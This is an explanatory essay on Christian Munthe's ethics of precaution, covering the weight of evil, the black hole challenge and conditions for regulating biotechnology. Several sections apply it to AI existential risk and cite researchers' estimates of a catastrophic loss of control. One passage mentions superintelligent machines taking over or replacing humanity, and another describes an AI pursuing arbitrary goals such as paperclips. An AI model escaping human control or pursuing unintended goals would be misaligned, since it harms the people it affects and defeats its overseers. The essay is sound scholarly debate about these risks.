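# Christian Munthe on precaution and the risks of artificial intelligence

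## Munthe's theory of precaution, set out in 2011

Christian Munthe is professor of practical philosophy at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden and works on ethical problems in health care, technology and environmental policy. In *The Price of Precaution and the Ethics of Risk* (2011), he asks when it is wrong to expose people to dangers that nobody fully understands, and how much a society should give up to avoid doing so.

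The book belongs to a long debate about the precautionary principle, a family of norms that call for or permit action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved it. Asbestos is a standard example of what supporters want to prevent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* entry, regulators often ignored a possible danger because science had not yet established the cause, and by the time it had, as with asbestos and lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Participants at a 1998 conference at Wingspread went further. They wanted precautions even where cause and effect remain partly unproved, and they put the burden of proof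 on whoever proposes the activity.

Ordinary risk-cost-benefit analysis ranks options by expected value and counts their opportunity costs. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of losing €1,000 has an expected value of −€10. Its opportunity cost is what people give up by choosing it over another option. Munthe keeps both ideas, but he doubts that a harm always counts the same as a benefit of equal size, or that people can use the standard method to decide when to stop gathering information.

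### The requirement of precaution and the charge of paradox

Under Munthe's core norm, which he calls the requirement of precaution, we have reason to make sure that nobody undertakes an activity that may cause great harm, unless someone has shown that it does not impose "too serious risks". In *Precautionary Principle*, an encyclopedia article that restates the position, Munthe (2020) treats this wording as a framework that leaves open how well supported a danger must be before an activity "may" cause harm, which risks are too serious, and what counts as showing that an activity does not impose them.

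Critics argue that any norm of this kind forbids every option, including inaction, and so guides nobody. If the norm prohibits anything that may cause a major disaster, it rules out almost everything, because almost any action may cause one under some chain of events, and so may doing nothing. If it demands certainty that an action is safe, no option qualifies, because people are never certain about empirical matters. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm pressed a version of this argument in 2002, as did the legal scholar Cass Sunstein in 2005. They held that a defender can escape it only by ignoring the costs and risks of precautions. Sunstein concluded that ordinary cost-benefit analysis was the only sound alternative. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent*, a paper in the journal *Risk Analysis*, describes the complaint as a dilemma in which weak versions of the principle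 are trivial and strong versions rule out the precautions they call for.

Munthe accepts that the argument defeats absolute versions of the precautionary principle, on which the mere presence of a danger is enough to rule out an option. He denies that it defeats a version on which all the options, including the status quo, are compared by how serious their risks are. He therefore turns the objection into a requirement that any acceptable precautionary principle must not systematically ban everything. The reply is sound but incomplete at this stage, because a graded principle needs an account of what makes one risk more serious than another. Sunstein could fairly say that once someone has supplied that account, the result will be cost-benefit analysis under a different name.

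In 1979 the German philosopher Hans Jonas proposed that nobody may ever risk the extermination of humanity, however unlikely it is. His principle fails the same test. Munthe (2017), in *Precaution and Ethics*, a report for a Swiss federal ethics committee, answers that risks differ from actions, because a person can choose never to commit a certain act but cannot choose an option with no chance at all of contributing to human extinction. Every policy carries some slight chance of it, as does every refusal to adopt one, so Jonas's ban forbids them all.

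A follower of Jonas might retreat to a softer rule that people could at least obey, which is to always take the option with the lowest probability of extinction. But this rule would let the smallest reduction in that probability outweigh any sacrifice, and Munthe also holds that no single factor can justify unlimited sacrifice for the sake of caution. Justifying this limit proved hard, and Munthe later named the problem the black hole challenge. Emergency medicine offers an example in favor of flexibility. Doctors may sometimes try a poorly understood and possibly very harmful procedure on a patient who has a grim prognosis and no effective treatment, though the same procedure would be unacceptable for anyone else.

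### What caution costs

Munthe starts from two kinds of irresponsibility that the law also recognises. A reckless person exposes others to risk without a sufficiently important benefit to justify it. A negligent person decides with too little information about the risks. Avoiding either takes some effort or restraint, and Munthe calls the downsides the price of precaution. These are the direct costs of reducing or studying a risk, the new risks and harms that the precautions create, and the benefits that people lose or receive late.

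The book's main example is a genetically modified crop that would give a rich harvest without the toxins and artificial fertilisers of modern farming, and so would reduce serious environmental damage already under way. But scientists can also describe scenarios, probable enough to take seriously, in which the crop later alters the ecosystem so much that humans and many sentient animals suffer very serious harm. If a government holds the crop back for testing, researchers spend money and time that could have produced more certain benefits elsewhere. The tests may also harm the animals or plants used in them. During the tests, farmers go on spraying and fertilising, and the resulting environmental damage is likely to be the greatest drawback of the delay.

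Researchers can always refine their evidence further, so a demand for proof of safety can continue indefinitely, and so can the damage in the meantime. Munthe expects most people to regard such a strict demand as "moral lunacy". Planting the crop everywhere tomorrow, with no safeguards, would be "just as preposterous". The example is persuasive about the two extremes, partly because Munthe stipulates that both dangers are real and serious. In actual disputes, the parties often disagree about whether they are. The example also doesn't show where between the extremes a government should stop.

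### Investigation as one option among others

Any estimate of risk may change when new information comes in. Munthe uses the term "knowledge gap" for missing, uncertain or imprecise information that matters to a decision, and every real decision involves one. Ordinary risk analysis ranks the options given a set of figures, but it is much less helpful in deciding whether to act on those figures or get better ones.

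Economists use the value of information to decide whether to investigate further. An investigation is justified if the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than the investigation costs. In *The Black Hole Challenge*, Munthe (2019) grants that such methods can dismiss some knowledge gaps, because no possible finding would change the choice, but objects that they leave most gaps unresolved. To use the method, a decision-maker must already have some idea of what a study might find and how likely each finding is, and must know what makes a decision good. A convinced Bayesian would reply that rough probabilities are always available. That is a fair reply for a routine drug trial, but Munthe's objection is stronger for the long-term behaviour of an ecosystem, where rough probabilities may be little more than guesses.

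Munthe himself holds that we always have a moral reason to seek better information before deciding, but that this reason is never conclusive. It always applies because acting responsibly includes informing oneself, whether or not the new information turns out to be useful. If it were conclusive, nobody could ever stop investigating, and the paralysis that made the absolute principles unworkable would return.

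Munthe sets out ten options for a new technology such as the crop. At one end society uses it immediately, and at the other it never does. In the eight options between, society spends increasing amounts of time and resources on investigation before deciding. Waiting is no longer the safe default, because each length of delay has to be judged on the same terms as immediate use and permanent refusal. A short field trial might well be worth a few more seasons of pesticide damage, while a trial lasting a generation is not worth the damage done in that time.

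### How much more a harm should count

Comparing the options requires deciding how much a possible harm weighs against a possible benefit. Munthe places the answers on a line. Extreme lack of precaution is at one end, where possible harm counts for nothing, and extreme precaution is at the other, where possible harm outweighs everything. Risk neutrality is between them, where a risk of harm and a chance of benefit with equal expected value cancel out.

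A simple formula makes the line easier to read. Suppose an option offers a benefit of size B with probability p, and a harm of size H with probability q. It passes if

p × B ≥ w × q × H,

where w is the weight on harm. Extreme lack of precaution sets w at 0. Risk neutrality sets it at 1. Extreme precaution lets w grow without limit.

In *The Price of Precaution*, a set of lecture slides that reproduces the relevant page of the book, Munthe argues that a harm is always at least as important as a benefit of the same size. Any weight below 1 is therefore irresponsible, and the responsible positions range from risk neutrality up to, but not including, extreme precaution. Someone could accept this minimum and remain risk neutral. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has suggested that the popular call for more precaution may be only a complaint that real decisions fall below the minimum because people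 are too optimistic about technology. Munthe agrees that risk neutrality alone would raise the price of precaution in many areas of policy, but wants to add a weight of evil, which sets w above 1 in the formula and so gives possible harms more moral importance than possible benefits of the same size.

The book's best-known argument for this uses two lotteries. One offers an even chance of winning or losing €1, the other an even chance of winning or losing €10,000. Their expected values are

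0.5 × €1 + 0.5 × (−€1) = €0

0.5 × €10,000 + 0.5 × (−€10,000) = €0.

Under risk neutrality they are on a par, but Munthe observes that most people would consider them significantly different because of how much is at stake.

The lotteries show that expected value in euros is a poor guide to which gambles to take. They don't show that harms deserve extra weight, because each additional euro is worth less to people the more money they have. If someone has €20,000 and their welfare follows the logarithm of wealth, as textbooks often assume, winning €10,000 adds ln(30,000/20,000), or about 0.41, and losing it subtracts about 0.69. The expected change is −0.14, while for the €1 lottery it is practically zero. A risk-neutral person who counts welfare instead of euros would therefore avoid the €10,000 lottery without giving extra weight to harms (w = 1).

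Munthe also gives a moral variant, which compares the risk of breaking a minor promise to a friend with the risk of murdering the friend. Nobody should take the second gamble, but even a risk-neutral person would refuse it, because its good outcome is only that no murder happens, which is no gain to balance the loss. A cleaner test would pair an even chance of killing one person with an even chance of saving another. Many people would refuse that gamble, and their refusal does support a weight of evil. It rests on the common belief that harming someone is worse than failing to help. Munthe appeals to this belief too, and it seems to support his argument more than the lotteries do.

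Even if one accepts a weight of evil, the lotteries don't show whether it should vary. With w fixed at 2, the small lottery scores −0.5 and the large one −5,000, so a constant weight is enough to separate them. Munthe prefers a weight that varies, and compares two kinds. Under what the book calls simple progressiveness, the weight rises with the size of the harm, so that a harm ten times as large is more than ten times as important. Under relative progressiveness, the weight rises when a good-enough option exists, meaning an available choice with an acceptable mix of risks and benefits. Such an option makes riskier choices harder to justify but doesn't rule them out, since a riskier choice may promise enough benefit to be worth the risk.

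Munthe illustrates relative progressiveness with a new drug for a serious condition. If there is no other treatment, the acceptable price of precaution is low. It is still above zero, because the side effects might be worse than the illness. If patients already have a decent therapy, they can rely on it while researchers study the drug, so the acceptable price is higher.

An example with invented figures shows the difference. The untreated illness has a value of 0. The drug has an 80% chance of an improvement worth 60 and a 20% chance of side effects worth −100. The existing therapy, where there is one, is certain to give an improvement worth 20. Each kind of extra weight, when it applies, triples the importance of the side effects, so the drug scores 48 − 20 = 28 without extra weight and 48 − 60 = −12 with it.

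| Weight on harm | No existing therapy (alternative worth 0) | Decent existing therapy (alternative worth 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk neutrality | 28: use the drug | 28: use the drug |
| Simple progressiveness | −12: leave the illness untreated | −12: keep the therapy |
| Relative progressiveness | 28: use the drug | −12: keep the therapy |

Simple progressiveness is based only on the side effects, which are the same for everybody, so it can leave a patient with no treatment. Its defenders could answer that the untreated illness is also a serious harm and deserves extra weight, which would narrow the gap. Relative progressiveness gives the answer Munthe wants in both cases. It also counters the suspicion that a graded principle is only cost-benefit analysis renamed, because under it patients with a decent therapy should pass up a drug with the higher expected value. The real disagreement between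 Munthe and a risk-neutral critic would be over whether passing up that drug is wise or wasteful.

In Munthe's theory, people in dire circumstances may reasonably take risks that people in comfortable ones should not, provided that nobody else can supply and pay for a safer solution. If someone can, the case for caution applies again, and those who are better off have a duty to pay for it.

### What is good enough, and how much weight?

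The theory needs a standard for when an option is good enough. That standard could vary with the situation, so that the options always include a reasonable compromise. Munthe finds this implausible, and gives life expectancy as an example. If everyone already lives to 300 and a risky technology might extend that to 400 or 500, every option is more than good enough, and hardly any added risk seems worth taking. If the available life expectancies are 30, 40 and 50, none is good enough. Munthe therefore leans towards a standard that stays the same whatever the options are, but has not said what it is. In 2019 Munthe acknowledged that presentations of the theory had not solved this problem.

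Niklas Möller, reviewing the book in the philosophy journal *Theoria*, found its central case for precaution as a moral norm convincing and its defence of the norm's practical use plausible. Munthe (2013) quoted that verdict on a blog and noted that Möller also had criticisms. The philosopher of science Daniel Steel was more critical in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He thought that Munthe, in banning paralysing principles, had misunderstood a simpler demand for consistency, and that the theory relied on controversial ethical doctrine that a precautionary principle does not need.

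In *Precaution, Bioethics and Normative Justification*, a review essay on Steel's book, Munthe (2015) replies to both points. On consistency, Munthe argues that Steel's condition tests whether the principle behind a particular precaution would also forbid that precaution, while Munthe's own condition tests whether the principle forbids everything. This seems right, and the two conditions are compatible. The reply on ethical doctrine is less complete. Munthe denies taking sides among the established moral theories and points out that Steel needs ethics too, because Steel defends precaution by citing past failures to prevent harm, and judging those failures to be errors worth correcting requires a moral standard. This is a good objection to Steel, but it doesn't show that harms deserve extra weight in the first place.

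The book lists the size of the weight as a further difficulty. In the drug example, the new drug scores 48 − 20w and the old therapy scores 20, so the old therapy scores higher once w exceeds 1.4. Two officials could accept every part of Munthe's theory and still give patients opposite advice, if one set the weight at 1.3 and the other at 1.5. For ordinary decisions, Munthe is content to let institutions settle such things by convention, as drug regulators do when they fix in advance how much evidence a licence requires. Regulators need not prove that the cut-off is exactly right, because at some point reaching a decision matters more than further certainty. By 2019 Munthe had come to regard the theory as too unspecific for dangers on the scale of human extinction, where it is much harder to say that deciding matters more than being sure.

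## AI and other extreme risks in Munthe's work, 2015 to 2019

In February 2015 Munthe wrote two blog posts about existential risk research, the study of possible threats to humanity's survival. Munthe (2016), in *New paper on precaution and existential risk*, described the posts as slightly tongue-in-cheek, but they led to a public debate in Stockholm, a reply in a book by one of the field's supporters, and the 2019 paper on the black hole challenge.

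Munthe did not deny in his post of 1 February that such threats exist. He complained that people had always known humanity might perish, perhaps by its own doing, and that most moral theories already gave reasons to prevent it. The only new idea he could find was that the mere possibility of a catastrophe justifies large sacrifices, whatever else the money might do. He mentioned AI once, in passing, when he wrote that the field's advocates urge caution about synthetic biology and about "real" A.I. and androids ("if it ever comes to appear"). He added that they typically ignore what ethicists had already written about how much caution is reasonable given a technology's benefits. He offered no view on how dangerous such an AI would be.

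### The existential risk argument and Pascal's wager

Munthe reconstructed the usual argument in five steps, with the migration of humanity into space as the example of a protective technology:

1. A technology T might prevent or reduce an existential risk E.
2. It would be extremely bad if E came about.
3. So, if E would otherwise come about, it would be extremely good to prevent it.
4. So, if E would otherwise come about, it would be extremely good to have a working T.
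5. So there are good reasons to spend substantial resources on investigating T and perhaps developing it.

Steps 3 and 4 apply only if E would otherwise come about, and step 5 drops that condition. The argument also leaves out how likely E is, how likely T is to work, and what T costs. A supporter could repair it by requiring that

P(E) × P(T works) × value of preventing E > cost of T.

But if the value is large enough, almost any probabilities will pass, and the repaired argument recommends T however remote the danger is.

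The existential risk argument has the same form as Pascal's wager. The 17th-century mathematician Pascal argued that it is rational to bet on God's existence, however weak the evidence, because the bet may bring eternal salvation and avoid eternal damnation. Munthe therefore asked why people who accept the existential risk argument don't go to mass. He pointed out that both arguments ignore rival possibilities and lost opportunities. People can imagine countless catastrophes, and countless gods with conflicting demands, but nobody can bet heavily on all of them. The money for space migration and the Sundays a believer spends in church could instead go towards reducing poverty by proven methods.

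In debates about AI, the argument is usually reversed, with the technology as the danger and restraint as the remedy. The same gap remains before step 5, because even if restraint might prevent a catastrophe, that doesn't settle how much restraint is worth its drawbacks. The philosopher Karim Jebari pointed out in response to the post that there are better arguments for taking such risks seriously. Munthe agreed on 6 February, adding that the conclusions then become less obvious.

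### The 2015 talk

The posts led the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm to invite Munthe. Munthe spoke there on 8 April 2015, and Olle Häggström, a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology, commented on the talk. The slides are undated, but they almost certainly come from this talk, because they have the same title and subtitle as the institute's announcement and mention an article in press in 2015.

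AI is one of three main examples in the slides. Munthe wrote that it might bring major advances in collective decision-making and "wealth for all", but that it might also undermine civilisations and lead to a machine takeover. The other two examples are the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some physicists feared might destroy the world, and space technology, which might one day rescue humanity or might be "an economic black hole" that uses up every available resource for nothing.

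Munthe's main point was that precaution can count against restricting technology as well as for it. Humanity may need AI, geoengineering or synthetic biology to prevent other disasters, so halting or crippling them may itself impose an extreme risk. Research into unclear dangers also uses money that could go to clearer and more tractable ones. Munthe concluded that the reasons to halt technological advance "may not be that demanding" beyond the ordinary reason to avoid unnecessary hazards. But he added that clearer problems that are easy to solve may be a reason to hold off on new technology until society has dealt with them, and that a weight of evil may strengthen that reason.

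The argument refutes the assumption that halting AI is automatically safe, but it doesn't show that the risks of halting and continuing are equal. Suppose, with invented figures, that other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and that advanced AI would remove them completely. A five-year halt would then add about half a percentage point of extinction risk, so it would reduce the overall risk of extinction only if it lowered the risk from AI itself by more than that. Whether the reasons to halt are modest depends on the size of these risks, which Munthe did not estimate.

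The last slide lists four ways in which the end of humanity "need not be (such) a bad thing". In one of them, superintelligent machines originally made by humans replace humanity peacefully and painlessly, and have qualities at least as valuable as humanity's. Munthe presented this as a possibility and did not say it was likely.

Involuntary loss of control, the outcome that most worries AI safety researchers, does not meet these conditions. According to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term, in which "most people could die". That would be neither peaceful nor painless. The machines might also lack valuable qualities. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, recalls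 the standard argument that very high intelligence is compatible with almost any ultimate goal, including making as many paperclips as possible. Even a painless replacement would be wrong on many moral views if the people replaced had not agreed to it. The slide is a fair reply to anyone who thinks that human extinction is bad by definition, but it gives little reason to worry less about losing control of AI.

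### Häggström's three replies

Häggström answered the blog posts in *Here Be Dragons* (2016), a book about dangerous science and technology, and Munthe responded in 2019. Häggström began with the familiar objection that Pascal's wager supports no particular action because religions make so many incompatible demands. Munthe replied that imaginable catastrophes are just as numerous, so the existential risk argument either also supports no particular action or supports putting everything into preventing the first catastrophe that comes to mind. He compared the second conclusion to walking into the first church one passes and staying there to pray.

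This parallel seems weaker than Munthe suggests. Serving one god may anger another, but tracking asteroids doesn't make pandemics worse, and a society can put some effort into both. The parallel works better for AI, because holding AI back might reduce one extreme risk while leaving people more exposed to others.

Häggström also argued that the probabilities of religious doctrines, unlike those of existential risks, are very poorly supported by evidence. Munthe classed this as a de minimis rule, a rule for ignoring risks below some threshold, and objected that the threshold is arbitrary. Such a rule also fits badly with the case for urgency, since advocates want people to act on very uncertain dangers. One could instead require evidence of a certain quality, but Munthe thought the only way to set that requirement was to ask how much time and money people should spend on clarifying remote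 possibilities, which was the original question.

The philosopher Huw Price has since defended a less arbitrary threshold. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price (2023) holds that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He applied this to critics who had dismissed talk of extinction from AI as fearmongering. As a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk, he suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. With eight billion people at stake, even that rate means 800 expected deaths. Price's rule explains why a remote risk of extinction deserves attention when an equally remote risk of a broken leg does not. It doesn't determine how much attention the risk deserves, and if the harm counts as infinite, no risk of it is small enough to ignore.

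Häggström also replied that he and, he believed, other advocates ask only for a moderate effort to investigate these risks. Munthe doubted this, because the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a leading figure in the field, had called for making existential risk prevention a global priority. Even if the demands were modest, Munthe wanted to know what justified that, given how much is supposed to be at stake. In a review of the book, also titled *Here Be Dragons*, Bergström (2016) found the same tension. Häggström seemed to accept that humanity should spend nearly everything on its survival, but resisted that conclusion.

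Häggström does set a limit in one of the book's thought experiments. *Harbingers of Doom*, a hostile review from Debunking Denialism, describes a one-in-a-million chance that a lunatic in Germany can set off a doomsday weapon, which the US president could prevent by killing everyone in the country with nuclear bombs. If extinction would mean losing 10¹⁶ future lives, an estimate of Bostrom's, the expected loss is 10¹⁰ lives, more than a hundred times the population of Germany. Häggström would still refuse to bomb, because he thinks some acts are wrong whatever the calculation shows. This limits what a government may do to people but not how much it should spend, so Munthe's question remains unanswered. An advocate could fairly reply that a society spending almost nothing on a danger can know that it should spend more without knowing where to stop.

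### The black hole challenge

Munthe defines an existential risk as a knowledge gap that includes the possibility of an ultimate harm, so the term covers dangers whose probability nobody can state. The black hole challenge is to justify any limit on what people spend against such a risk. The usual reason to stop investigating is that making a decision eventually matters more than being certain, but this seems to fail when the possible harm is the end of everything valuable. Daniel Steel's requirement that precautions be efficient does not help, since people can spend everything they have efficiently. Giving larger harms more weight makes the problem worse.

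Munthe's examples in the paper are meteorites and runaway biotechnology or nanotechnology, not AI, so applying the challenge to AI extends the argument. A 2019 podcast, *Munthe on the Precautionary Principle and Existential Risk*, covered the same problem, and its notes include the question of whether the result is a black hole or "total decisional paralysis". The difference matters when there are several existential risks, because there is then a case for spending the same money on each of them.

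A defender of expected value could reply that even astronomical stakes allow a limit on spending, as long as the stakes are finite and the returns fall quickly. Suppose the first €1 billion lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10,000, each further billion achieves half as much as the one before, and health programmes save 200,000 lives per billion. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the first billion saves 800,000 expected lives, the second 400,000 and the third 200,000, so spending should stop after the third. If we count 10¹⁶ future lives, it should stop after the 23rd. Munthe passes over this reply too quickly when he calls standard decision theory feeble here. But nobody knows how quickly the returns fall for a real existential risk, and finding out would take money and time.

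#### A good-enough option

Munthe's first solution uses the ten options for a new technology, which range from immediate use (O0) through ever longer investigation to permanent refusal (O9). If O5 is good enough, choosing any of O1 to O4 would show too little concern for the knowledge gap, and choosing any of O6 to O9 would sacrifice too much. Society should carry out the investigation in O5 and then decide, knowing that more research would have produced better information.

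This depends on what makes O5 good enough. Munthe had already turned against a relative standard, on which every situation contains some good-enough compromise, because of the life-expectancy examples. Existential risks give him another reason to oppose it, because when one side of the comparison is an almost infinite harm, there is no middle ground and the only "compromise" is to spend everything.

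An absolute standard, which stays the same in every situation, would allow a limit even here. Humanity need not shut down public services, or stop providing clean water and fighting antibiotic resistance, to pay for an escape to other stars. Few people would disagree, but Munthe assumes that a limit exists without deriving one.

Another difficulty is that in Munthe's theory, a good-enough option makes *riskier* options harder to justify. This explains what is wrong with O1 to O4, but not with O6 to O9, which are more cautious. To rule those out, Munthe must also count the harm done by delay as a risk, and that harm may look negligible compared with the risk of extinction.

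Anyone applying the idea to AI would have to decide whether life without more advanced AI is good enough. Someone who thinks it is, as in the case of the 300-year lives, should accept a long delay, while someone who focuses on the people now dying of diseases that AI might help cure will want a shorter one.

#### End points fixed in advance

Munthe's other solution is practical. People are reluctant to begin large projects with no clear end, and once they begin, they keep finding reasons to continue. Munthe expects that without limits, they will neglect existential risks altogether and overspend on lesser ones. He therefore proposes that institutions set end points and exit conditions before they start. These can be somewhat arbitrary, since their purpose is to make a sensible effort possible, and a rough rule that people follow may work better than a perfect one they resist. Similarly, when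 security experts demand very complicated passwords, people write them down, which makes the system less secure.

Munthe finds this slightly more promising than the search for an absolute standard, and he is probably right in the case of a government setting a budget. But he supports his psychological claims only by trusting readers to think of examples, and some of those claims now look doubtful. He wrote that one threat of ultimate harm after another leaves people unable to engage. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a post by the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic and accused AI labs of "gambling with our lives", drew more than 110 million views. Viewing a post takes little effort, though, and Munthe's claim was about people's willingness to commit time and money.

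He also leaves open where to set the end points. Suppose a government funds five years of research into a danger, and in the fifth year new evidence makes the danger look more serious. Stopping as planned would ignore that evidence, but if the plan allows an extension whenever the danger still looks serious, the spending may never end. Munthe says the end points should be conditional, which helps only if someone can say in advance which findings would justify continuing.

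### Whether AI risk is Pascalian

Many AI researchers would reject the comparison with Pascal because they don't think the probability is tiny. After Coxon's resignation, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, Fortune (2026) reported. Hubinger added that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, that is, ensuring that an AI far more capable than people has the goals its makers intend. The estimate concerns future systems, and Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* (2026) led its issue of 15 September with the resignation and the public attention that followed. Axios described estimates of 10%, 20% and sometimes far higher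 as routine among leading researchers.

Häggström now estimates the risk in double-digit percentages, and in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* he calls the AI chapter of the 2016 book very much out of date. He still thinks that expected value becomes unreliable for very small probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, and he would not condemn a project on that calculation alone. At 10%, the figure is 800 million, and the argument does not depend on counting future generations or trusting very small probabilities.

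These estimates are personal judgements about something that has never happened, so Munthe's term "knowledge gap" still applies. But insiders' judgements can be very informative. Price recalls that NASA's managers aimed for a shuttle failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in 135 launches. Hubinger's figure would have to be 100,000 times too high for the true risk to be one in a million. For anyone who finds such estimates even roughly credible, Munthe's comparison with Pascal fails as an objection to taking AI risk seriously.

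The objection still has some force against particular measures, because a decision about a measure should depend on how much it lowers the risk. A project that lowers the risk by one in a billion saves an expected eight lives among people now living. To argue that the project should be a global priority, its supporters would have to count 10¹⁶ future lives, and their reasoning would again be close to Pascal's.

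A high estimate also doesn't show at what level of risk to stop spending on precaution, and it makes the black hole harder to escape by giving people a stronger reason to spend. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would not halt AI development for an extinction risk below 2%, because AI might save humanity from other dangers, a point Munthe also made in 2015. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately, since at 2% per release, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 releases. Even as a limit on the total risk, 2% is 200,000 times the aviation figure that Price suggested as an upper bound. If governments accepted Hubinger's estimate and managed to cut the risk to 1%, Aaronson would let development continue, though the risk would still be 100,000 times Price's upper bound.

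## When precaution justifies regulation: Munthe's work of 2017 and 2020

Munthe's fullest account of regulation is a report that the Swiss Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH) commissioned in 2016 and published in November 2017. It covers technologies that change non-human organisms, from ordinary breeding to gene drives, which spread a chosen gene quickly through a wild population. It does not cover AI. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle (version 2)*, lists AI among the technologies to which ethicists have applied precautionary ideas, but recommends no policy for it. Anyone who wants to derive an AI policy from Munthe's work therefore has to adapt the report's conditions for regulating biotechnology.

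The 2017 report concerns whole systems of rules. A defensible system may allow some uses that regulators should have stopped and block some that would have done no harm, just as a speed limit sometimes slows a driver who could safely go faster.

### Conditions on a precautionary argument

Munthe believes that philosophers of precaution now largely agree on several conditions that any argument for or against a restriction must meet. These conditions rule out bad arguments but don't determine how much caution is right.

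One condition is that reasons must not be arbitrary, so a reason that counts in one case must count in every relevantly similar case. Supporters of a biotechnology sometimes argue that regulators should not impede it because its benefits may be large. The same reasoning would justify abolishing safety rules for new medicines and for toxic chemicals in the workplace. Opponents of genetically modified (GM) crops are just as inconsistent if they object to possible irreversible effects on ecosystems but accept conventional breeding, which can have such effects too. Some also complain that GM seeds make farmers dependent on a single company, though patients often depend on a single drug manufacturer. An opponent can be consistent by demanding stricter rules for conventional breeding as well, so the condition can reveal that two views conflict but does not determine which one should change.

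People must also be able to follow the guidance, which rules out paradoxical principles that ban every option. Regulators who suspend a technology until they know more about it must therefore allow the experiments that would supply that knowledge, or the suspension can never end.

Proportionality means that the mere presence of a risk or a benefit does not settle whether regulation is justified. Regulators should also choose the cheapest way to achieve a given level of caution. *Precaution in the environmental field*, the ECNH's 2018 statement of its own position, gives a good example. Before the first Moon landing, people feared that the astronauts might bring back microbes with catastrophic effects on Earth. The fear was plausible at the time, but the landing went ahead, and the astronauts went into quarantine on their return.

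Which precautions are proportionate can change as knowledge improves. Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2016 for updating the special laws on GM organisms that many countries passed in the 1980s and 1990s, when scientists knew much less about these organisms. But Munthe pointed out in 2015, in reply to Daniel Steel, that proportionality doesn't determine how much caution to aim for. If one government wants a one-year field trial and another wants ten years, each can run its trial as cheaply as possible.

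Regulators should also not favour a technology because it is old or because it is new. Munthe compares biotechnologies by the physical scale at which they intervene, the complexity of the system they act on, how far their effects spread and how long they last, whether anyone can reverse those effects, and how well people understand the overall consequences. On most of these measures, moving a species to a new continent does worse than editing a plant's genes in a sealed laboratory. Yet many laws single out GM organisms by the foreign genetic material they contain. Gene editing can leave none, so an edited plant may escape rules that apply to an almost identical older product.

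Munthe argues for technology-neutral regulation, which is based on a technology's risks and uncertainties rather than its type. He accepts special rules for one technology while there are drastic gaps in knowledge about it, but says regulators must revisit those rules. They should also phase out old technologies when clearly safer ones become available. He admits that people who use the old ones will resist, and that a workable policy may have to tolerate some imbalance.

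He goes further and says that assessing new biotechnologies is only marginally more important than assessing established ones. This seems too strong. Centuries of plant breeding have produced the kind of evidence that nobody has about gene drives, and Munthe himself treats missing knowledge as a reason for caution. He answers that familiarity makes people overrate safety, and that today's affluent societies survived a long history of mistakes by luck. That is a good reason to examine the record of old technologies more closely, but a technology with a long record is still usually better understood than one with none.

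The remaining condition is that regulators compare a product with the other options. Munthe criticises regulators who test a product against a fixed safety level and ignore the dangers of what people are already doing. For example, some have proposed releasing gene-edited mosquitoes to fight the Zika virus. To illustrate with invented figures, a regulator might reject anything with more than a 1% chance of serious ecological damage. If the mosquitoes carry a 2% chance and the insecticide they would replace carries 5%, the rule keeps the more dangerous method in use.

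### The entry threshold

Regulators can't examine everything, so they need an entry threshold, the level of possible danger or uncertainty at which a technology becomes subject to regulation. A threshold based only on likelihood might exempt nuclear power stations, because major accidents are improbable, while one based only on severity would cover almost anything, because people can imagine most technologies causing a catastrophe. Drug regulators rely on evidence instead, and require research to support the claims about every new medicine.

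Combining these ideas, Munthe would exempt an application from review only if its risks and benefits are very well known and include no sufficiently likely or severe danger. Regulators should consider all the use that would follow from an approval, not just the single application. A lower threshold of danger would subject more technologies to review and mean giving up more for the sake of precaution. Munthe would set the threshold somewhere between the extremes and concedes that any more exact position is controversial.

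The ECNH requires plausible scientific indications of serious damage before precaution applies. Whoever wants to go ahead then bears the burden of proving that the damage is extremely improbable or scientifically absurd. Without such indications, the committee sees no duty of precaution, because people cannot respond to a danger they have no idea about. Under Munthe's rule, poor knowledge is enough to require a review. His rule seems safer for a technology that nobody has studied, since nobody will find signs of harm without looking, but it would also delay many harmless products.

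Munthe allows the threshold to be rigid. It could cover every biotechnology that interacts with complex natural systems, however urgent or promising a particular use is, as long as it covers old technologies as well as new ones. This can be fair because crossing the threshold leads only to closer scrutiny, which everyone in the same position faces. The judgement that follows has to be flexible, because a poorly understood crop might be worth planting in a famine but not where farmers already have a good enough option. A rigid threshold still delays even products that pass review easily.

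### Why the benefit comes first

Once an application crosses the threshold, Munthe would consider its possible benefits before its risks. Almost every biotechnology carries some risk, and even a small risk is not worth taking for a product that offers almost nothing beyond existing options. Such a product does not need a full risk assessment. In the formula for weighing benefit against harm, its p × B would be close to zero and could not balance any substantial q × H. Munthe's example is a new variant of a consumer product that mainly helps a company keep its place in the market. A product that met a serious need would go on to an assessment of its risks and knowledge gaps.

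This order saves work, but it requires regulators to recognise benefits early. Inventors often don't know what their technology will be good for, and knowledge gaps affect benefits as much as risks. Munthe asks only for a substantial chance of benefit, not proof, but someone still has to estimate that chance.

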